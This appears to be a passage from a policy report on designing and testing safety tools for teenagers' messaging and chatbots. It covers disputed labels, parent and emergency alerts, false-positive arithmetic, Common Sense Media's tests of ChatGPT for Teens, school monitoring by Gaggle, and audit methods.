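1. The teenager taps the label and sees the message that triggered it.
2. They mark the label as wrong. They can add a reason but don't have to.
3. The phone deletes an ordinary label at once. It keeps a label for a serious threat, marked as disputed, until someone has reviewed it or it expires.
4. If the teenager wants a person to review it, the phone shows exactly which words it will send and leaves out the friend's replies where possible.
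5. The reviewer answers by a stated date and gives a reason. The teenager can follow the complaint and mark it as urgent.
6. If the label was wrong and an alert has gone out, the operator sends a correction to everyone who received it.

Some teenagers will delete accurate labels, including some who are bullying someone. If a label exists only on the teenager's own phone, deleting it does little harm, because nobody was going to act on it. The greater danger is that someone grooming a teenager could tell them to mark every warning as wrong. Corrections about insults should therefore never switch off warnings about sexual approaches from the same contact. As with MOSafely's corrections, the operator should also check contested labels before using them to retrain the classifier.

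The operator, not the teenager, should have to show that a label is accurate. If a reviewer can't tell whether a 15-year-old was insulting someone or quoting an insult, the operator should delete the label.

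## Deciding when to alert a parent or another adult

A mistaken alert to a parent or another adult is much harder to undo than a mistaken warning to the teenager, who can dismiss it without anyone else knowing. The operator can send a correction, but a parent won't forget having read that their child might be suicidal. Before sending any alerts, the operator should therefore decide which dangers qualify, how much certainty to require, whom to tell and what to disclose. The choice of dangers should come first, because the kind of danger affects how much certainty is enough and who can help.

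Many parents would rather have alerts than constant access. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that alerts about worrying messages were the kind of oversight parents most often wanted, whatever their child's age. But parents who want alerts can still disagree about what should trigger one.

### Which dangers qualify

An alert makes sense when the possible harm is serious and hard to undo, and an adult could do something about it that the teenager probably can't do alone. Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, sexual approaches by adults, and credible threats of violence meet this test most clearly. Insults between classmates and sadness after a breakup usually don't. A teenager's sexuality isn't a danger, so the tool shouldn't have a category for it.

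OpenAI alerts a linked guardian to serious concerns about self-harm, to signs of disordered eating that could threaten the teenager's health, and to the permanent closure of an account over violence. It is also introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over violence. The alerts about violence aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, news, politics, general anger or abstract questions, according to a July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), OpenAI's Swedish page announcing its parental controls. Every operator should publish a similar list of exclusions so that teenagers know what they can write about without worrying.

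Disordered eating is a harder case. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* quotes the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who supports alerting parents because one of the most effective treatments gives them an active role in restoring the teenager's weight. Fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever being treated for it. She accepts that some parents are unhelpful or even contribute to the problem. Her argument is convincing for a pattern that lasts weeks, but less so for a single question about calories.

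Instagram alerts parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager tries to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm a few times within a short period, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, told parents and teenagers about the alerts before they began, and extended them to supervising parents worldwide in August 2026. Instagram already blocks these searches and shows helplines instead, so the alert's main effect is to inform the parent.

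Requiring several searches avoids alerting a parent when a teenager searches once out of curiosity. But a teenager who is worried about a friend or writing an essay might also search several times. Meta admits that it will sometimes alert parents without real cause, though it gives no figures.

A similar system now covers conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that people review every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert, and that it alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. If the bullied 15-year-old told this chatbot that school had become unbearable, a reviewer could reasonably decide either way, and Meta's rule would favour telling the parent.

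No operator can tell who will attempt suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explain that earlier attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A person can also move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. They quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide in the next couple of years. An alert should therefore tell the adult that the teenager wrote something worrying, without predicting what the teenager will do.

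### How certain the tool should be

Suppose 500 of the messaging tool's 100,000 teenage users are in crisis in a given month. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, and it wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,500 teenagers:

Real cases flagged = 500 × 0.90 = 450

False positives = 99,500 × 0.02 = 1,990

Share of flags that are real = 450 ÷ 2,440 = 18%

If every flag led to an alert, more than four in five alerts would frighten a family for nothing.

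Suppose people review the flags and pass on 95% of the real cases and 10% of the false positives. The operator then sends about 428 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so about 68% are correct. But the reviewers read the messages of 2,440 teenagers, of whom 1,990 were not in crisis. They also dismiss 22 real cases, in addition to the 50 that the classifier missed.

The operator could instead make the classifier more selective. The table compares the example above with a stricter setting that catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.3% of the other teenagers.

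| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are real | 18% | 54% |
| Teenagers whose messages reviewers read | 2,440 | 649 |
| Correct alerts after review | 428 | 333 |
| False alerts after review | 199 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 68% | 92% |
| Teenagers in crisis with no alert | 72 | 167 |

The original setting triggers alerts for 95 more teenagers in crisis, but 169 more families get a false alarm, and strangers read the messages of about 1,800 more teenagers.

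Which setting is better depends on how much good a correct alert does and how much harm a false one does. Call these B and H, and let *p* be the probability that a flag is real. On average, an alert does more good than harm if

*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H, which means *p* > H ÷ (H + B)

If a correct alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, *p* only has to exceed 10%, so even the unreviewed flags would qualify. The best argument for a low threshold is that a missed crisis can end in death, while most false alarms probably end in an awkward conversation. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI similarly accepts some false alarms because it considers alerting a parent better than staying silent.

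However, B varies from home to home. If the guardian is violent, an alert may do harm even when the teenager really is in crisis. B is then negative, and being more certain about the crisis doesn't make it safer to tell that guardian.

False alarms also add up. If the classifier checks everyone again each month and its errors are independent, within a year it will wrongly flag about 22% of the teenagers who are never in crisis. With review, about 2.4% of all those never in crisis, or roughly 2,400 teenagers, will be the subject of a false alert. A parent who has already had two false alarms may not take the third alert seriously. Meta also says that sending too many unnecessary alerts would make them less useful.

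### What human review costs

Reviewers can often recognise a song lyric or a joke that a classifier misclassifies, but only if they see enough of the conversation around it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess flagged content for violence by looking at the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They use secure systems that limit their access to user data, which reduces the risk of a leak, but a stranger still has to read a teenager's private messages.

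OpenAI told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before alerting a parent, and that it aims to do so within an hour of the teenager's message. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, wanted to know how many chats OpenAI reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. At ten minutes a case, the 2,440 flags in the example would take about 407 hours a month, roughly the work of two and a half people. At the same rates, 10 million teenagers would require about 250 reviewers, some working at night.

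The reviewers also need to understand the teenagers they are reading about. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media points out that teenagers in the United States talk about distress differently from those in the Netherlands or Singapore. A reviewer who knows only one of these cultures may dismiss a real crisis or mistake an ordinary complaint for one.

Adding human review would reduce the messaging tool's privacy, because the phone would have to send messages to a reviewer. The operator should use the stricter setting for alerts and the more sensitive one for private warnings. Even at the stricter setting, nearly half of the alerts would be false without human review, so the tool should check with the teenager before sending an alert.

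### What tests of ChatGPT's alerts found

In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's alerts with explicit messages about suicide and self-harm. According to Torney, alerts took between 24 and more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and sometimes none came.

Common Sense Media tested the alerts again in 2026 to find out what would trigger one. It created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. The testers played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was self-harming and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures, but none triggered an alert.

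Common Sense Media did receive four alerts during its wider tests of how ChatGPT responds to questions about mental health:

| | Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A 13-year-old's, linked to a parent's | Another 13-year-old's, linked to a parent's |
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
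| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

OpenAI doesn't promise an alert for every message, so dividing two alerts by 541 prompts wouldn't give the system's sensitivity. One alert may be enough for a week of worrying conversations, but a delay of three days is much too long for a teenager in crisis. The faster alerts after the launch are encouraging, although two are too few to show that OpenAI has fixed the delays. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI didn't send another when the testers kept writing about the same dangers.

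OpenAI disputes the results from the new accounts. Its spokesperson Eric Porterfield told NPR that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the researchers didn't wait long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

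Common Sense Media found that it had linked some of the accounts for less than the three-hour activation period OpenAI specified. But Tom Siegel, who led the research, told NPR that several others were past that period and still produced no alerts. He stood by the conclusion that parents can't rely on the alerts.

OpenAI's objection is a good reason to disregard the accounts linked for less than three hours. The remaining accounts are still evidence against the system, but their conversations followed similar scripts, so a single weakness could explain several of the missed alerts. OpenAI also didn't turn on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, so conversations before then couldn't have triggered one.

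Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. The tests fit this explanation but don't prove it. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had probably also been linked for longer than the new accounts, and at least some were paid, while the new ones were free. Researchers would need to hold the same crisis conversation on old and new accounts, all linked for a day, to separate these explanations.

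The activation delay is itself a problem. The current version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, says it may take up to a few hours before alerts can be sent. An earlier version said that alerts were on by default once the accounts were linked and didn't mention a delay. A parent who links accounts because they are worried about that night needs to see on the screen exactly when the alerts will start.

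ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This funding would be more likely to make the group lenient than harsh.

Common Sense Media says that when it tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Families who sign up for such an app probably expect close attention. Providing the same service to every teenager who uses a general chatbot is harder, as Common Sense Media partly accepts, but its tests show that fast alerts are possible.

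### What monitoring in schools has shown

Schools have used these alerts for longer, and reporters have obtained records that companies rarely publish. Lurye (2025), in the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. In one case, the school called photography students to the principal's office over suspected nudity, but the students' own copies of the pictures showed that the software was wrong.

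These mistakes also got past Gaggle's human reviewers. If reviewers in the example of 100,000 teenagers let through 43% of the false positives instead of 10%, about a third of the alerts would be correct. An operator shouldn't assume its reviewers will do better until it has measured their performance. But a report a school calls a nonissue may still have been worth checking, and Lawrence officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

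*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reported on the school district in Vancouver, Washington, which accidentally gave reporters thousands of student documents. In one year, Gaggle issued alerts about almost 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At one arts school, it issued alerts about roughly a quarter of the students, including a girl whose short story contained a mildly violent scene.

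School staff described benefits from the alerts. A counsellor in Vancouver said that families often don't know about a student's problem, and that the alerts create a chance to help. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that staff would read anything it flagged. But the Vancouver counsellor also said that students find ways around the software once they realise it is flagging them, so the alerts may gradually miss more of the students who want to hide something.

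The harm from an alert also depends on what the people who receive it do next. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke a 13-year-old girl made in a chat with friends. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, and officers arrested her that morning. According to her family, they strip-searched her, kept her in a cell overnight and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Gaggle could have known about the state's reporting law when it sold the software to the school.

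In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved a life, but an attorney from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

No independent research shows that school monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. A 2023 study by RAND, a US research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's three-year monitoring contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor. A school without enough staff to follow up its alerts would probably do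 better to spend the money on a counsellor.

### Whom to tell

A parent is usually the right person to tell. Most parents care more about the teenager than anyone else does, and they can stay with the teenager through the night, arrange treatment or remove something dangerous from the house. A school counsellor may be unavailable when the crisis happens, and a company's reviewer doesn't know the teenager. Many teenagers never tell an adult about a serious problem, so without an alert some are left to deal with it alone. People who oppose alerts have to accept that some of these teenagers would have got help if the tool had alerted someone.

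But an alert can expose something the teenager had good reason to hide. In the Vancouver documents, Bryan and Lurye found that at least six students had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly because of that risk. Even an alert that doesn't mention sexuality can cause this harm, because a parent who learns that a teenager is in distress will naturally ask why, and may search the teenager's room or phone.

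Even a correct and prompt alert can put a teenager in danger. One of the four teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father, and the testers warned ChatGPT in one message that he would react violently if it contacted him. They counted the missing alert as a failure, which was fair because the girl needed urgent help. But if the linked guardian was her father, a working alert would have gone to him. A good test of alerts should check who receives them as well as how quickly they arrive.

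OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which lets users choose someone to be told about serious concerns involving suicide, is only for adults. A 17-year-old with a violent parent therefore can't use it to choose an aunt or a friend. The teenager could link to the aunt as a guardian, but the aunt would then also control the account's settings. OpenAI should offer teenagers a version of Trusted Contact that gives the contact no control over settings.

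A teenager choosing their own contact might pick a friend of the same age who can't cope with the responsibility, or an adult who is manipulating them. Parents can also fairly object if a company tells someone else, but not them, that their child is suicidal. The messaging tool could reduce these problems by asking for two adults at setup, one of them a guardian unless the teenager chooses otherwise. Before each alert, the teenager could choose which adult receives it. The tool would contact the other only if the first didn't respond and the danger was urgent, and it would never contact someone the teenager had marked as unsafe.

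Alerts can also discourage teenagers from confiding in anyone. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) said that some young people prefer an AI companion, even when they have people to talk to, because they fear a breach of confidentiality. If the AI then reports them to a parent, they may stop talking to it too. An Oklahoma student told Bryan and Lurye that after learning her school used Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A short, public list of what triggers an alert should make this less likely, because teenagers who don't know the rules may assume that everything does.

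### When to call emergency services

Emergency services can reach a teenager within minutes, but a mistaken call can do much more harm than a mistaken message to a parent. Saltz and Leibowicz report that sending responders to someone in crisis can endanger people from minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people who have been through suicidal crises avoid helplines because they fear being taken to hospital against their will.

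Under the earlier formula, if a mistaken call does as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* has to exceed 50%, compared with 10% for a message to a parent. The operator should also require that the danger is imminent and that no safe adult has responded.

Meta contacted emergency services about possible suicide risks more than 19,000 times last year because of posts on Facebook and Instagram, and is now building the ability to do the same for conversations with its chatbot. The figure doesn't show how many of those people were in danger or what happened to them. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Under a separate policy, it notifies the police of threats to other people if the risk is imminent and credible.

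The messaging tool doesn't collect location data, so it couldn't direct an ambulance to the teenager. It can show the teenager a button to call emergency services, and tell the chosen adult to call if they can't reach the teenager. An adult who knows the teenager can tell the responders about a disability, a medical condition or a fear of the police. Collecting every user's location for these rare cases would be hard to justify, but the phone could request the teenager's location during an emergency.

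### What the alert should disclose

Existing tools give adults very different amounts of detail:

| Tool | What the adult learns |
|---|---|
| Family Advice Suite, lowest level | The child might be a victim of cyberbullying |
| Family Advice Suite, middle level | Also the suspected bully's name and, if the family agrees, the child's Facebook wall, photos and friends |
| Family Advice Suite, highest level (the default) | Also a link to the suspicious part of the chat |
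| ChatGPT | The child's name and the type of concern, with advice and no transcript |
| Instagram search alert | The teenager repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm |
| Gaggle | School staff can see a screenshot of what the student wrote |

The lowest level is a better default than the Family Advice Suite's, since the teenager can always show the parent more. Parents could reasonably argue for the Suite's default. A parent who reads the suspicious part of the chat can see whether the bullying is serious and which classmate is involved, and may notice that the software has misread a joke. Charalambous and colleagues show guardians the chat only when there is an incident and the child has consented to this level of access, but a child may find it hard to refuse a setting that a parent wants. In the 15-year-old's case, the highest level could also show the parent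 the friend's replies.

ChatGPT's alerts protect the privacy of the conversation well but leave out when it took place. Without the time, a parent can't tell whether the teenager was in distress ten minutes ago or three days ago, which call for very different responses. Common Sense Media wants alerts to include the time and more detail about the conversation. Adding the time is clearly right, because it reveals very little. More detail is harder to justify as a rule, since a sentence about what upset the teenager could reveal their sexuality or an accusation against the parent reading it.

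A parent who learns only the type of concern from a brief alert may imagine something worse than what happened, or demand to see the phone. The alert should therefore include a first step, such as calmly asking whether the teenager is safe, and a note that the parent can help without reading the messages. If a life is in immediate danger, the operator can disclose a specific detail that someone needs to prevent a death, but it still has no reason to send the whole conversation.

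### Telling the teenager first

Teenagers should normally know about an alert before the adult does, so that they can prepare for the conversation, explain what happened in their own words or point out a mistake. A surprise alert can also damage trust in people who had nothing to do with it. In Durham, a teacher promised a student confidentiality for an assignment about mental health without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. A classmate said the student was "blindsided" when the software alerted school officials to what the student had written.

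The main objection to telling the teenager first is that it could make a crisis worse. They might panic, leave the house or turn off the phone. Someone manipulating them could also use the delay to tell them what to say. When there is an immediate threat to life, the tool should therefore tell the teenager and the adult at the same time.

It would also be a mistake to let teenagers cancel any alert they choose, because many people in crisis deny it. Suppose the tool asked all 2,440 flagged teenagers whether the flag was wrong, and 80% of those who weren't in crisis said yes, but so did 40% of those who were. If it cancelled the alert for everyone who said yes, it would send 270 correct alerts and 398 false ones, and no adult would hear about 230 of the 500 teenagers in crisis. Human reviewers in the earlier example left only 72 without an alert, though human review intrudes more on privacy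 than asking the teenager.

A fair compromise is to let the teenager's answer delay an alert and to involve a reviewer only if the teenager agrees. In the messaging tool, this could work as follows:

1. The 15-year-old writes that school has become unbearable. This is too ambiguous for an alert, so the tool asks privately whether they are safe and offers a helpline and a list of adults they could talk to.
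2. Later, the teenager writes something that clearly suggests they might harm themselves. The tool tells them that it will alert Sam, the adult they chose, in ten minutes, and shows them the exact text of the alert.
3. The teenager can send it at once, add a sentence of their own or choose the school counsellor instead.
4. If they say the tool is wrong, they can let a reviewer read the words that triggered the alert. It then waits up to 30 minutes for the reviewer's decision.
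5. If they refuse the review, or the reviewer agrees with the tool or doesn't answer in time, the alert goes out.
6. Sam confirms that they have read it. If they don't, the tool contacts the second adult, unless the teenager has marked that person as unsafe.

Alerting an adult at the fifth step takes control away from teenagers, and some will stop using the tool as a result. This is easier to accept because they agreed to the rule in advance and chose who would be told. If a 17-year-old has chosen to receive the results alone, the tool would stop after offering help, which some families will find hard to accept.

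## Testing whether the safeguards work

The alert procedure is unproven until someone has checked that alerts reach Sam. Whoever approves a moderation tool for a school or company should ask for evidence that every safeguard works and run some of the tests independently, rather than rely on the operator's description.

| Safeguard | Test | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
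| Age | Use an adult's account as a 13-year-old would, for longer than the operator says a check takes | Error rates by age, and the time before settings change | The account keeps its adult settings, or a misjudged adult has to show ID to correct them |
| Consent | Refuse as the teenager, then accept and withdraw | The screens each person sees, and what each answer changes | The tool does the same thing whatever the teenager answers |
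| Data minimisation | Follow an invented message from capture to deletion, including backups | A purpose and deletion date for every field | A field with no purpose, or a copy that outlives its date |
| Anonymity | Ask an outside team to find volunteers who agreed to have their records included | The team's results, and the total ε for published statistics | The team identifies anyone |
| Encryption | Record where a test phone sends data, then ask staff to open a test message | A list of who holds each key, and an outside security report | Staff can read a message that the operator says they can't |
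| Notices | Ask teenagers to explain in their own words who receives alerts | Their answers, by age | Many of them are wrong about who will find out |
| Warnings | Send insults, jokes and quoted insults, then try every button | Sensitivity and false positives for each kind of message | The tool accuses a supportive friend, or refusing takes more effort than accepting |
| Alerts | Send messages that warrant an alert from new and old accounts, by day and at night | The share that arrive, the delay and the share that are correct | An alert is missing or late, or goes to an adult the teenager marked as unsafe |

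Some of these failures should end the review. If an alert goes to an unsafe adult, or staff can read messages that the operator calls unreadable, the approver should reject that version. If a notice is confusing, the approver should wait until the operator has rewritten it and repeated the test. The approver should sort the possible failures into these two groups before testing, because almost any failure can seem minor once a launch date is close.

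### How many tests are enough

Suppose the operator promises that at least 95% of warranted alerts arrive within an hour. A tester sends ten messages that warrant an alert, and all ten alerts arrive on time. This is weak evidence, because a tool that delivered only 80% of alerts on time would get the same result in about 11% of such tests.

If a tool delivers exactly 95% of alerts, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is 0.95 to the power *n*:

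0.95^58 = 0.051

0.95^59 = 0.048

A tester needs 59 successful deliveries in a row to show with 95% confidence that the tool delivers at least 95% of its alerts. A tool that delivered fewer than 95% would pass this test less than one time in 20.

Allowing for one miss takes 93 tests, and allowing for two takes 124. The tester has to choose the number beforehand. If the tester plans 59 tests but continues to 93 whenever the first 59 include one miss, the tool gets two chances to pass. A tool that delivers exactly 95% of alerts would then pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of less than 5%.

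Small tests can also fail good tools. A tool that delivers 98% of alerts has only about a 30% chance of delivering 59 in a row. A test of 208 alerts that allows up to five misses raises its chance of passing to about 76% without lowering the standard. An operator whose tool fails the short test can fairly ask for the longer one.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent. Sending 59 versions of the same sentence from one account is closer to repeating one test 59 times. The tester should vary the wording, account history, time of day and language, and should test each kind of danger separately. A tool that catches every message about self-harm may miss most signs of disordered eating, and a combined score could hide this. A good result applies only to messages like those in the test, which may be more explicit than what teenagers write.

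### False positives and privacy in the same test

A tool that sent an alert about every message would pass the 59-message test. The tester therefore has to send harmless messages too, and many more of them, because most of what teenagers write is harmless. To show with 95% confidence that the tool wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless messages, the tester needs 2,995 in a row without a flag. At a 0.1% rate, the messaging tool would still produce about 5,000 false flags a day.

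Ordinary chat should make up most of the harmless set, or the result won't predict how many false flags families will see. A second set should contain difficult cases such as song lyrics, school essays, slang, and a teenager repeating someone else's insults. The tester should report results for the two sets separately.

An operator could improve both scores by sending every conversation to a large model on its server and keeping the full history. Testers should therefore record what data leaves the phone during the same tests, and afterwards check what the operator has kept.

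All three results have to come from the same version of the tool on the same settings. In the earlier example of 100,000 teenagers, the classifier caught 90% of real cases on one setting and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the other teenagers on the stricter one. A sales page that quoted both figures together would be misleading, because neither setting achieved both.

### What the ChatGPT for Teens assessment teaches about method

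Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens (13 July to 17 August 2026) and half afterwards (25 August to 28 September). Because OpenAI introduced the teenage version gradually, the testers confirmed that their accounts had it before repeating the same prompts on the same kinds of account.

The mental health prompts were the best part of the study's design. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the 390 different prompts warranted a crisis resource. If they had decided after reading the replies, a sensible-sounding answer might have persuaded them that a prompt was less serious than it was. Testers recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional, mentioned a general medical resource or encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

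On the 201 prompts, the share of replies with any crisis resource fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. If the replies were independent, the difference between two such shares would typically vary by about four percentage points by chance. The three-point fall in replies with any crisis resource could therefore easily be due to chance, but the ten-point fall in replies that named a hotline probably wasn't.

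Common Sense Media expects products to score at least 95% on its most serious harms, and ChatGPT fell below that on three of the five. A stricter standard would require statistical confidence that a product meets the 95% threshold, which allows at most four misses in 201 prompts. ChatGPT missed about 52, too many for small-sample error to explain the shortfall.

The assessment has several limits, most of which Common Sense Media states itself:

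- The underlying model may have changed between July and late September. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because a change that appeared on those accounts too would point to the model.
- All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The results may not hold for other countries or languages.
- The testers didn't try voice mode, image generation or group chats.
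- Nobody measured how often different raters agreed.

Agreement between raters matters because simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two raters score 100 replies and agree on 90, and each marks 85 as containing a resource. They would agree on about 74.5% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

(0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.61 reflects meaningful disagreement between raters. Raters will rarely disagree about whether a reply names a hotline, but they may well disagree about what counts as a general medical resource.

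OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings, which it still disputes. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports OpenAI's reply that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks, longer than the seven-day age test. OpenAI also says its own larger-scale data shows more hotlines appearing for users under 18 during the period. Both sides could be right about hotlines, since more teenagers discussing a crisis can raise the total even if each crisis message is less likely to get one. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared. Common Sense Media says OpenAI has published no safety data for individual features that would let outsiders check them.

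The testers also found that teenagers could avoid some of their parents' time limits. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately lets teenagers leave Study mode during the hours a parent has chosen. An approver should therefore ask what each control is supposed to do, then check whether parents would understand that from the screen.

**Who paid for the assessment.** The funders of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute include the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. According to the California State Assembly, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, then paused the effort. These ties could bias the assessment toward either leniency or harshness. Publishing the prompts and scoring rules, as far as safety allows, would let other testers repeat the assessment,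 which would make the funding matter less.

### Involving teenagers without exposing them to harm

Only tests with teenagers can show whether a 15-year-old understands a notice or finds a warning patronising. These tests don't need to have them read crisis messages or meet a hostile stranger.

An advisory board is a good place to start. Ma and colleagues report that the seven teenagers on MOSafely's board criticised early prototypes and suggested changes ranging from clearer privacy controls to a design that would take control away from platforms. The researchers call their approach "mature safely", in contrast to "fail fast", where developers discover serious flaws after teenagers are using a product. But seven volunteers can't establish how often a classifier is wrong, and teenagers who enjoy advising researchers may be more confident than those who most need help. An operator should pay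 its board, include teenagers with experience of foster care or monitoring, and tell them which suggestions it rejected and why.

Adults can test safeguards in dangerous situations with accounts for invented teenagers. These accounts should contact only one another, so that no real teenager receives a threatening message. Some tests are unacceptable even with such accounts. WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says* describes a test of 47 of Instagram's 53 safety tools for teenagers. Researchers left out two of the other six because testing them would have meant uploading harmful content. For such tools, an approver can instead ask the operator for evidence and record that nobody outside the company has tested them.

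If the operator's staff call the police about a crisis invented for a test, responders may be unavailable for a real one. The tester should arrange for a senior person at the company to stop such calls without telling the reviewers which accounts are fake. The adults who write and read the test conversations need breaks and someone to talk to, since the material can distress them too.

The next step is a staged release. The messaging tool could start with 100 teenagers who have agreed to take part, then expand to 1,000 and 3,000 before it reaches all 100,000. If a fault affects one teenager in 1,000, the chance of seeing it is about 10% among 100 users, 63% among 1,000 and 95% among 3,000. The first stage will therefore usually miss rare faults, and passing it mainly shows that nothing is badly wrong.

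During the trial, the operator should turn on private warnings before alerts to adults, because a wrong warning does less damage than a wrong alert. Recording what the crisis classifier would have flagged, without acting on it, would measure errors without frightening any families, but the operator could detect a real crisis and do nothing. At the least, the tool should offer the teenager help whenever it detects a crisis. The operator should also decide beforehand what would stop the expansion, such as a single alert to an unsafe adult.

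### What audits and certificates check

Independent tests of existing safety features show the risk of relying on a company's description. Researchers audited 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. They asked whether each feature works as described and whether a child can realistically use it, according to an article from the Social Science Research Council.

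Only 35 of the 86 features passed. Northeastern Global News reports that 34 were broken or very easy to get around, and nine were counted as missing because the researchers couldn't trigger them. The other eight were buried in settings. One of the missing features was an Instagram prompt that should ask users to reconsider a hurtful comment. It didn't appear when one teen test account clearly bullied another.

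The researchers used accounts with teenagers' birthdates and accounts belonging to adults aged 25 or over. Egypt Independent reports that they tested each feature as an ordinary teenager, as a teenager trying to avoid it and, for limits on messaging minors, as an adult trying to get past them. An approver can copy this design at little cost. But the audit covered social platforms in general, and a feature that works as described may still have a classifier with many false positives.

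In the UK, companies can apply for a certificate based on the Children's Code. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Technical Requirements for Age Appropriate Design for Information Society Services* (2021) set out criteria in 15 areas, matching the Code's standards. Assessors check, for example, whether privacy settings are high by default and whether children can tell when a parent is monitoring them. The company must also publish its impact assessment, although it can remove sensitive details. A company that says it doesn't tolerate bullying must have adequate ways to deal with incidents quickly.

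An Age Appropriate Design certificate covers only how a service handles personal data, so it is little evidence that a bullying classifier works. Companies can also skip testing their privacy information with users if they record their reasons. The UK regulator's register entry, ICO's *Age Appropriate Design Certification Scheme (AADCS)*, says the scheme's approval remains valid but is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A separate scheme, described in ICO's *Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS)*, tests whether age assurance products work. An approver who sees a certification mark should ask which scheme it refers to.

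Another scheme rates companies on their own documents. The Mental Health Coalition's *First Ever Standards and Ratings to Protect Teen Mental Health Online* (2026) announced colour-coded ratings of how platforms protect users aged 13 to 19, particularly from content about suicide and self-harm. Companies volunteer and submit descriptions of their policies and tools, which an independent panel of experts evaluates. Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system* reports that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap have said they will take part, and that the coalition has worked extensively with Meta. Such a rating can reveal a missing policy, but it can't replace tests on real accounts, because many features in the audit didn't work as the companies had described.

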